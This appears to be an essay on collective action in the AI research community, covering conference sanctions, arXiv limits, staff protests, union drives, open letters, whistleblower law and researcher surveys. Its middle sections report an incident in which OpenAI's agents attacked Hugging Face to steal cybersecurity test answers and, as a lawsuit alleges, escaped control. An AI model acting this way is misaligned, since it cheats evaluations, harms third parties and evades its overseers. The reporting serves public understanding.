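ICML caught 506 reviewers who had used language models in 795 reviews after agreeing not to. Of these, 398 were reviewing others' work as the designated reviewer for a paper of their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions, without considering the papers' merits. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews broke the rule.

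The true number of offenders was probably higher, because reviewers could defeat the trap by rewording the chatbot's text, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period. The penalty also fell on co-authors, who may have known nothing about the breach. That is hard to defend as fair, though it gives authors a strong reason to choose their designated reviewer carefully.

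ICML succeeded where ethics review struggled because it had a precise rule that each reviewer had explicitly accepted, physical evidence of a breach, and control over something the offender badly wanted. The evidence was available because reviewers have to submit their work to the organisers, whereas a company that trains a model for its own use doesn't have to submit anything.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also allows the organisers to reject all papers by a reviewer who misses deadlines or writes low-quality reviews. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, rejects papers whose authors used language models extensively without disclosing it. At NeurIPS, authors and reviewers who collude lose all their papers under consideration, and the organisers may inform other conferences as well as the colluders' universities or employers. NeurIPS lists almost the same penalties for violating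 its code of ethics. The organisers could punish dangerous research quite severely if they agreed on what it was and could recognise it.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv's problem in 2026 was volume. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support requests, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Authors were using AI to write papers faster than volunteer moderators could check them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors took up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time.

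arXiv had already tightened its rules several times. Gault (2026) reports that it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-generated work. Then, on 1 October, it limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Moderators had previously decided for themselves when to slow an author down. Boboris called the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv worked out what good practice should be.

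arXiv can enforce this rule almost perfectly, since it only has to count papers and refuse the third. Yet the total rose to a record 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit on each person doesn't limit the number of people. One month's figures can't show whether the total would have risen further without the rule, and arXiv may still have spared its moderators the worst offenders. But full compliance did not reduce the thing that had prompted the rule. A norm that capped the size of each training run could fail in the same way if more developers started runs just below the limit.

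### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026, Chinese professional bodies forced, or at least hastened, a change in the rules of NeurIPS itself. The dispute took five days.

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published the handbook for its December conference. The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in California and has to obey US sanctions. In the handbook, the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a government search tool that covered many more organisations than the law required the foundation to exclude, including Chinese AI companies such as Megvii.

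On Wednesday 25 March, the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main learned society for computing, called on Chinese researchers to boycott the conference. It asked them not to submit papers or provide academic services such as reviewing. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the reviews.

In 2026, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the official federation of the country's scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Researchers elsewhere objected too. The Transmitter reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to a sanctioned institution, refused to review for the conference that year.

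On Friday 27 March, CAST said it would no longer accept applications to fund travel to NeurIPS, and would instead support attendance at Chinese conferences or at foreign ones that respected Chinese academics' rights. NeurIPS reversed the rule later that day, as Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS would exclude only those on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which it had applied before. The US government often uses that list against terrorists and drug traffickers. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers.

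CAST did not fully relent. Weeks later, The Wire China reported that CAST still refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when it assessed scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS said many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. CAST and other national bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive.

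### Why the boycott succeeded

The Chinese bodies controlled funding and recognition that researchers needed. A scientist who ignored the CCF's appeal might lose a travel grant and would get no credit from CAST for an accepted paper. The physicists who boycotted missile defence research in the 1980s had no material reward to offer colleagues for joining them. CAST's power was more like the NIH's power over recombinant DNA research than that of an independent learned society.

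NeurIPS also needed Chinese researchers. According to The Wire China, China overtook the United States in papers presented there in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. In a prolonged boycott, the conference would have lost a large share of its best work and many of its reviewers.

To meet the demand, NeurIPS only had to change a link and some wording, and everyone could see whether it had done so. Most importantly, US law did not require the broader rule. If it had, the foundation would have had to choose between its Chinese contributors and the risk of prosecution, and might well have kept the rule or tried to move abroad.

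NeurIPS might have corrected the rule without a boycott, because the rule was a mistake. Its organisers acted four days after publishing the handbook and within hours of CAST's decision on funding, so the pressure very probably made them act faster. We can't tell from the timing how much of this effect came from CAST's funding decision and how much from the wider outcry.

Researchers also gave up very little by joining the boycott. They were defending their own access to a conference, and they could send the same paper to ICML or ICLR without stopping a line of research. A boycott to restrain dangerous work would require members to give up results that might make their careers. The CCF and CAST showed that professional bodies can organise quickly when their members' interests coincide with the common cause, which is the easy case in Olson's theory.

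### Developers who need not publish

CAST could apply the same sanctions to dangerous research. If it refused to fund or give credit for papers on a particular technique, many university researchers would probably stop working on that technique. The sanctions would be much weaker against a frontier developer, which pays its own staff and earns its money from products.

Conference reviewers see a paper after its authors have finished the work, so rejection comes too late to prevent an experiment. The authors can still post the paper on arXiv or, if arXiv refuses it, on a company website. They can also publish nothing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Such secrecy can keep a dangerous method from spreading, as OpenAI hoped to do with GPT-2, but it also keeps conferences and repositories from examining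 the work.

A conference could put more pressure on a developer by refusing every paper from its staff, including harmless ones. Many researchers at these companies still want to publish, partly because publications help them find their next job. The sanctions dispute suggests how colleagues might react to a rule that excluded people because of their employer. Such a rule would also affect some of the organisers, since the 2026 NeurIPS committee includes staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. A company shut out of NeurIPS would lose some prestige and a good place to recruit, but it would keep its computers, customers and unpublished research.

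## Observation: collective action by AI company staff

A conference can't reject research that a company never submits, but the company's staff know about that research, and the company needs them to carry it out. Since 2018, staff at AI companies have tried to use this position to influence what their employers build. On military contracts, they have usually asked their employer to turn down the work, while on the pace of AI development they have mostly asked governments to act.

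### Project Maven

In March 2018, journalists revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone images. About 3,000 employees signed a letter in April asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. Several resigned. In June, Google announced that it would let the contract lapse and published AI principles. It promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

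Signing carried little risk while Google was competing hard for engineers, but those who resigned gave up well-paid jobs. Google gave up a small contract, although leaked emails showed managers had hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year.

The Pentagon continued all of the work with other contractors, above all the data-analysis company Palantir. In 2024, the US Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for software that had grown out of Maven, and a year later it raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. Belfield had observed that Google was more exposed to public opinion than Palantir, because Google needs the public to use its services while Palantir depends on a few large clients. The protest therefore moved the work to a company that was harder to influence in the same way.

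It had a longer effect on Google itself. In October 2018, the company dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. But in December 2022 it won a share of the contract that replaced JEDI, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its website, less than seven years after making it. Staff could not enforce the promise because managers could change company policy without their consent.

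Staff also had to discover each new project themselves. In August 2018, they learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly building for China. Two employees who circulated a letter against it complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google later abandoned Dragonfly but became less tolerant of protest. In April 2024, it fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

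### The KAIST boycott

University researchers succeeded more quickly in April 2018. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) had opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. About 50 AI researchers, most of them at universities in other countries, feared the centre would develop autonomous weapons. They pledged to boycott collaboration with any part of KAIST until its president promised that the centre would not. He did so within days, and they called off the boycott.

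The threat was credible because the signers could refuse to host visitors from KAIST without anyone's permission, and a research university needs foreign partners. They also risked little, since most of them could do without one institution in Korea. KAIST had little difficulty giving way because it said it had never intended to build such weapons, and it did not have to close the centre. The signers had no right to inspect the centre afterwards, so they could not confirm that KAIST kept its promise.

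### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using its products. It then looked for other suppliers.

Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to keep similar limits. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they accused officials of trying to make each company fear that another would give in, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

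This was a sensible response to the problem in the threshold game, where people hold back because they are unsure of each other. However, the letter could only show what employees thought, and executives would decide whether to sign a contract. By early May, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to supply the Pentagon on similar terms to Google's (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Anthropic was the only leading developer to refuse.

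On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported a separate effort at Google, where hundreds of AI researchers had asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's systems out of classified defence work. Their letter attracted more than 600 signatures. Within days, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". A spokeswoman said the company still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

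The protest was much smaller than the one in 2018. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then had about 85,000 employees, so 3,000 signers made up about 3.5% of the workforce. By 2026 it had about 190,000, and 600 signers made up 0.3%. The share was probably higher among the people who build Gemini, whose opinion matters more. But the signers announced no penalty if Google went ahead, and few of them will be able to see what the military does with the models on a classified network.

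### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some staff at Google DeepMind in London had already concluded that letters were too weak. They began to organise in February 2025, when Google dropped its weapons pledge. In the spring of 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the company voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would require management to negotiate with the union. Only CWU members could vote, and the union did not say how many there were, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff wanted.

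In May, the organisers formally asked Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, for about 1,000 staff. They wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. The CWU said its campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

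Google declined the request on 20 May. According to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), it described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. The talks failed. A CWU official complained that managers had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a formality. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

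On 12 November, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that rules on recognition disputes. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The committee may also have to decide who can vote. In another British case, a union and the employer of Wikimedia's UK staff could not agree whether to include managers in the bargaining unit. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) gives a hearing date of 29 October for that question alone, with a decision due by 20 November.

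At the start of December, DeepMind's staff were still waiting for their ballot. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the eligible staff at 1,200 and reported that the unions would win if more people voted yes than no. The organisers hoped that over half the office would vote.

The campaign may already have won one concession. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had helped with it, resigned over what she saw as too little human oversight in military uses of the company's AI. She then published her employment contract, which barred her from criticising DeepMind for the rest of her life. Liguori found no other frontier developer with such a restrictive clause. After her public campaign, the company began looking at how to amend existing contracts. Employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity might also have made managers more cautious with the union.

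### What staff can lawfully bargain and strike over

Even if the unions win the ballot, British law will not require Google to negotiate about military contracts. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, as DeepMind's managers have argued. The two sides can agree to discuss more, but the unions would have to persuade or pressure Google into it, and Google could still reject their demands on any subject it negotiates.

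The rules on strikes are broader. A British union can call a lawful strike after a ballot and formal notice if the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment, discipline or how the employer divides work among staff. A purely political strike does not qualify. In 1977, broadcasting staff planned to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled against them, but Lord Denning suggested that they could lawfully have asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. Another senior judge later warned that a union could not turn another kind of dispute into an employment dispute simply by demanding a new contract term.

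By this reasoning, DeepMind's staff would have the strongest legal protection if they went on strike for the individual right to refuse work. A strike to make Google cancel a contract with the Pentagon would be much riskier. But Google could get round a right to refuse more easily, by giving the refused work to someone else.

American law is less helpful. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even without a union, but it excludes supervisors and managers. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and conditions, but usually not over which customers they serve. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a cleaning company did not have to bargain over dropping a nursing home as a client, although it had to discuss the effects on staff.

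American employees who walked out only because they objected to a customer might lose their legal protection, and the company could then dismiss them. Even if they struck lawfully over pay, the company could hire permanent replacements. A separate provision protects people who stop work in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions, but only if the danger is at their workplace. It doesn't protect an engineer who thinks a model could kill people elsewhere.

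In November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, the kind of grievance that labour law was written to address. Google later stopped forcing full-time staff to take such complaints to private arbitration. The participants stood to benefit directly, which made them easier to organise.

Steinhorn cites official figures that put union membership at 3.7% in American computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 10% elsewhere. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) suggests that AI and immigration enforcement are giving Silicon Valley's office workers new reasons to organise. In Britain, a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that Google will let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK sites.

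### From a pause to a right to warn

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Time noted that the signatories included prominent figures such as Elon Musk but not the most powerful people at the AI companies, and that critics thought the proposal implausible.

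No company announced a pause. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Most signers were not training frontier models, so they risked nothing by asking for a pause.

Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who would not support a pause, signed a different statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not commit its signatories to any action.

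*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for something more practical. Thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers signed it, eleven of them from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They had good reason to be careful, because until recently, departing OpenAI staff had risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

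The website AI for Less Suffering summarises the four commitments that the signers wanted from companies. California made parts of them law in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026:

| Request in 2024 | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that bar staff from criticising a company over risk | Companies can't use contracts to block certain reports to managers or the authorities |
| A verifiably anonymous way to report concerns | Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel |
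| A culture that permits criticism to regulators and the public | Some reports to authorities are protected, but public criticism is not |
| No retaliation against staff who go public after other routes fail | None |

The law came about 15 months after the letter. Other campaigners and a state-appointed panel of experts also shaped it, so the thirteen deserve only part of the credit. Not all companies made the changes voluntarily, as Liguori's contract showed two years later. But the thirteen had asked for a specific change that a legislature could make, and some of it is now law.

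### *Pacing the Frontier*

In July 2026, staff found much broader support for a different request, which they published as *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). California later alleged in a lawsuit that hundreds of agents had taken part over about two and a half days.

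The signers asked only for US support in developing tools for pacing, both technical tools and arrangements between governments. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The conditional pledge proposed in May would require its signers to stop work if enough colleagues joined, but these signers made no such commitment.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Approximate share of staff that evening |
|---|---|---|
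| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% (of Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |

The shares come from slightly later counts and LinkedIn staff numbers, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They are rough and include many employees who do no research. Support was stronger among senior scientists, whom the organisers seem to have approached first. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recorded a total of 1,324 by 2 August. Almost nobody from xAI had signed.

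Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Staff at those companies could therefore sign without defying their employer, and some may have hoped to please it. Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names. Some may have preferred privacy, but if almost a quarter of signers would not be named on a letter their chief executives liked, a promise to stop work would probably attract far fewer signers.

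The signers also disagreed about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Vie McCoy did not want to stop and promised to fight a permanent pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a campaign group, told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted the option of one.

The organisers probably needed this vagueness to attract so many people. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that they had played down the danger. He said that if engineers disagreed this sharply about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. In reply, thezvi argued that signers could agree to prepare for a slowdown without first agreeing how bad the danger was. That is a fair defence of the letter as a way to influence the government, but it also means we can't infer from the number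 of signatures how many staff would support any particular limit on their work.

The results have been modest so far. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House, promising voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement. The accord fell well short of an international system for pacing AI, though such a system would take far longer than two months to build. OpenAI had paused some of its training in July, but Altman attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face.

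On 13 October, about 400 independent researchers from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee models capable of carrying out cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containing these models and keep a register of serious incidents (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). The signers argued that voluntary promises were not enough and that developers should at first isolate such models from outside networks.

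They too needed governments to create the body. Days earlier, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the bloc's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and blamed the recent incidents mainly on poor engineering. Containment standards could still help if he is right, since engineering rules could prevent such failures.

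### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had signed the July letter and had coined the term "pacing", which the letter made popular.

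OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no public details of what the three had done.

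Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied that they had followed the working norms of the time. Their open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied that they had leaked information to the press and said their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns. It argued that if normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, nobody at the company would know what was allowed. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies, and that he believed OpenAI had put its short-term interests ahead of safety.

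Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the policies and the messages. A company has a legitimate reason to protect security information, particularly after an attack, and good intentions would not excuse a serious leak. But OpenAI could have reduced the damage to trust by explaining what kind of disclosure it had punished. Safety staff who don't know what contact is permitted may avoid outside evaluators, who are among the few people who could detect a breach of a safety norm inside a company.

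### What whistleblower law covers

SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which probably includes the three researchers. It would protect them from punishment by a developer only if they reported something they had reasonable grounds to believe was a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They would not have to be right.

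The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. Many worrying discoveries would fall below this threshold, though an employee could still report that a company had made false statements about catastrophic risks.

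SB 53 protects employees only when they report to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, to their managers, or to colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Reports to METR, journalists or researchers at rival companies are not covered. SB 53 probably would not help the three if OpenAI dismissed them for what they told METR or other companies, but it might if they were dismissed for an internal safety complaint. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

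Staff have at least one receptive official to report to. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of endangering the public (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped. Engineers are most likely to notice such signs, and a court can impose penalties that a learned society cannot.

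British law protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety, and employers can't use a contract to prevent a protected disclosure. DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism therefore could not have legally prevented every warning, though few employees would want to test its limits in court.

None of these laws gives staff a general right to refuse dangerous work. If an engineer at OpenAI reports a catastrophic risk under SB 53, the company can still tell them to keep working on the project.

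### How well Belfield's explanation has held up

Belfield thought early activism had succeeded because AI staff were scarce and shared a strong professional culture. He opened with a remark by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that researchers had a lot of power and should "vote with their feet". He was cautious about the future, naming the supply of talent and the unity of the field as the main uncertainties. The later record supports some of his reasoning but suggests he gave too little weight to how much refusal harms an employer.

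| Action | What staff put at risk | What changed, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, 2018 | Little for signers; jobs for those who resigned | Google left the project; its weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
| KAIST boycott, 2018 | Collaboration with one university | KAIST gave an assurance within days |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Almost nothing | No company announced a pause |
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | Careers and good relations with employers | California enacted some of the requests, in force since 2026 |
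| Letters on Pentagon work, 2026 | Good relations with employers | OpenAI and Google signed contracts anyway |
| DeepMind union drive, 2025 onwards | Good relations with managers; Liguori gave up her job | A ballot is pending and the company may amend its contracts |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Very little | No international pacing system yet |

Staff told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and heavy spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. This fits Belfield's theory, but top researchers are still hard to replace. DeepMind has not laid anyone off for years, according to Steinhorn, and its managers worry a great deal about people leaving. Google nevertheless signed the Pentagon contract over the objections of hundreds of its AI researchers.

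One reason is that leaving has become a less useful threat. In 2018, an engineer who objected to military work could find plenty of well-paid AI jobs that didn't involve it. By May 2026, most of the leading American developers had agreed to supply the Pentagon, so anyone who left Google over the deal had fewer places to go. Belfield cited a small survey in which 16% of British AI workers said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. If the alternatives are similar, fewer people will leave, and those who do will have less effect on the industry.

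The government had also increased the financial risk of refusing. Google could abandon Maven in 2018 and lose little beyond that contract. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms had reason to fear losing business with every defence contractor. Belfield defined bargaining power partly as the ability to impose costs on the other side, and in 2026 the Pentagon could impose larger costs on Google than the 600 staff signatories could.

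He also suggested treating staff, managers and the government as three parties who all had to agree before leading companies would do military AI work. That described Maven fairly well. In 2026, managers and the government agreed without the staff, and the work went ahead. Staff can block a project only if enough of the people it needs are prepared to stop working, and nobody had organised them to do that.

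The unity of the field is harder to judge. Belfield worried that a larger community, whose members had not all attended the same small conferences, would be less cohesive. *Pacing the Frontier* showed that senior people at rival companies could still agree on a public warning. However, they agreed on a request to government, which is less useful evidence about whether they could agree to stop work. Belfield had also found that experts were most persuasive when they tried to influence policy early, before positions had hardened.

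The letters had no organisation behind them that could call a strike, and the DeepMind organisers are trying to supply one. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI systems need constant maintenance and that companies could not cope if their staff walked out, though she did not think a strike was close. Her colleagues want to win recognition soon, before the company can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

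## Surveys and experiments: what practitioners say and do

The organisers at DeepMind may soon learn from a ballot how many colleagues support them. For the rest of the field, surveys of researchers are the best guide. Many respondents say they would refuse dangerous work or resign over it, and a few experiments help show how reliable those answers are.

### The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers

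In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, or had published there in 2015 and taken part in an earlier survey. The 524 who replied each had a one in ten chance of winning a $250 gift card.

On the survey's 0-to-3 trust scale, scientific associations and an imagined international research organisation like CERN both scored above 2, while the European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Respondents working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, less than half the score it got from the American public. Researchers might therefore accept a rule from an international scientific body more readily than one from a defence ministry, though they were not asked whether the scientific body should be able to punish them.

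Most respondents (59%) agreed that institutions should review risky work before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues defined such a review as a discussion of at least an hour, involving the lead and senior authors, that could lead to a real decision such as withholding part of the research. This is a modest commitment, because the authors could still decide to publish everything. Only 22% thought researchers must always share a trained model, while 84% thought they must always share a general description of the methods. Fewer researchers would therefore object to a norm against releasing dangerous models than to one against describing how they work.

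Respondents also said whether they supported other researchers in their country working on two of three military or intelligence uses of AI:

| Use | Strongly opposed | Average, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) | Share of opponents who would do nothing if their employer took it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 | Under 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 | 3.5% |
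| Military logistics | 6% | 0.5 | 7.5% |

Among respondents who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on such a project if their organisation took it on, and 42% (31% of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to resign. Of all respondents, 25% said they would speak out publicly.

The questionnaire offered "resign or threaten to resign" as a single option, so the 31% who chose it include people who would make a threat and then stay. The figure therefore does not show that 31% of a company's researchers would resign at once, which few managers could ignore. Many respondents were also unlikely to face the choice, since a third were doctoral students and 80% worked in academia. In a sample of those who did not reply, the shares were a fifth and 68%. Respondents had less influential publication records than non-respondents, so the survey may under-represent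 the people an employer would find hardest to replace.

The low response rate leaves even more room for error. The true share would be about 5% if nobody who ignored the email would have resigned or threatened to, and 88% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't show where between them the true share lies.

The answers are also seven years old, and respondents gave them soon after Google left Project Maven, a decision that 59% of them supported and 9% opposed. The protest over Google's classified military contract in 2026 was much weaker than these answers would suggest, although that contract did not require staff to build an autonomous weapon.

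### Newer surveys of risk and speed

Surveys since then have mostly asked researchers what they fear and how fast the field should move. The best known, published in early 2024 by the research group AI Impacts, drew more than 2,700 responses. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the median estimate at a 5% chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similar. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers were invited. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, declined after reading the questions because he thought many assumed an "AI-doomer" view. AI Impacts replies that it asked about extinction in four different ways and got similar results. This answers the complaint about wording well, but it does not show how people who declined, like Dietterich, would have responded.

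*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that used an open question and got a different result. It asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and existential threats were not the main answer. The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still worry more about something likelier. But a norm against dangerous work needs people who think about the danger unprompted.

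Some experts also combine general concern with doubt about the size of the risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These experts might support more safety research but still reject any limit on their own work.

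Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten researchers in one survey thought developers should not build AI as quickly as possible, while 29% thought they should. Opinion seemed to have moved further towards caution by November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This figure combines people who want a somewhat slower pace with people who want a halt, and the two groups would probably sign very different pledges.

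The survey question closest to the issue of abstaining is about machine consciousness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed about 250 AI researchers on AI that has experiences of its own, using a scale where positive numbers mean agreement. The researchers leaned towards thinking such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI (0.29), but they disagreed that developers should never build them (−0.70) and supported adopting safeguards now (0.79). Researchers who see a hazard may therefore prefer precautions to a prohibition, as the biologists at Asilomar did.

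In the British Computer Society's 2026 survey, four in five members wanted recognised ethical training or certification. The members range from students to senior executives, according to O'Sullivan, and seven in ten named AI among their organisations' three biggest skills gaps. Their support for certification is relatively easy to give, because a certificate in a scarce skill helps its holder's career.

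### Does reading a code change decisions?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a code of ethics affects the choices developers say they would make. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on ACM's code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

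Participants then responded to eleven short dilemmas, many based on questions that programmers had posted online. The dilemmas covered topics such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting problems. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to responses to any of the eleven dilemmas, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

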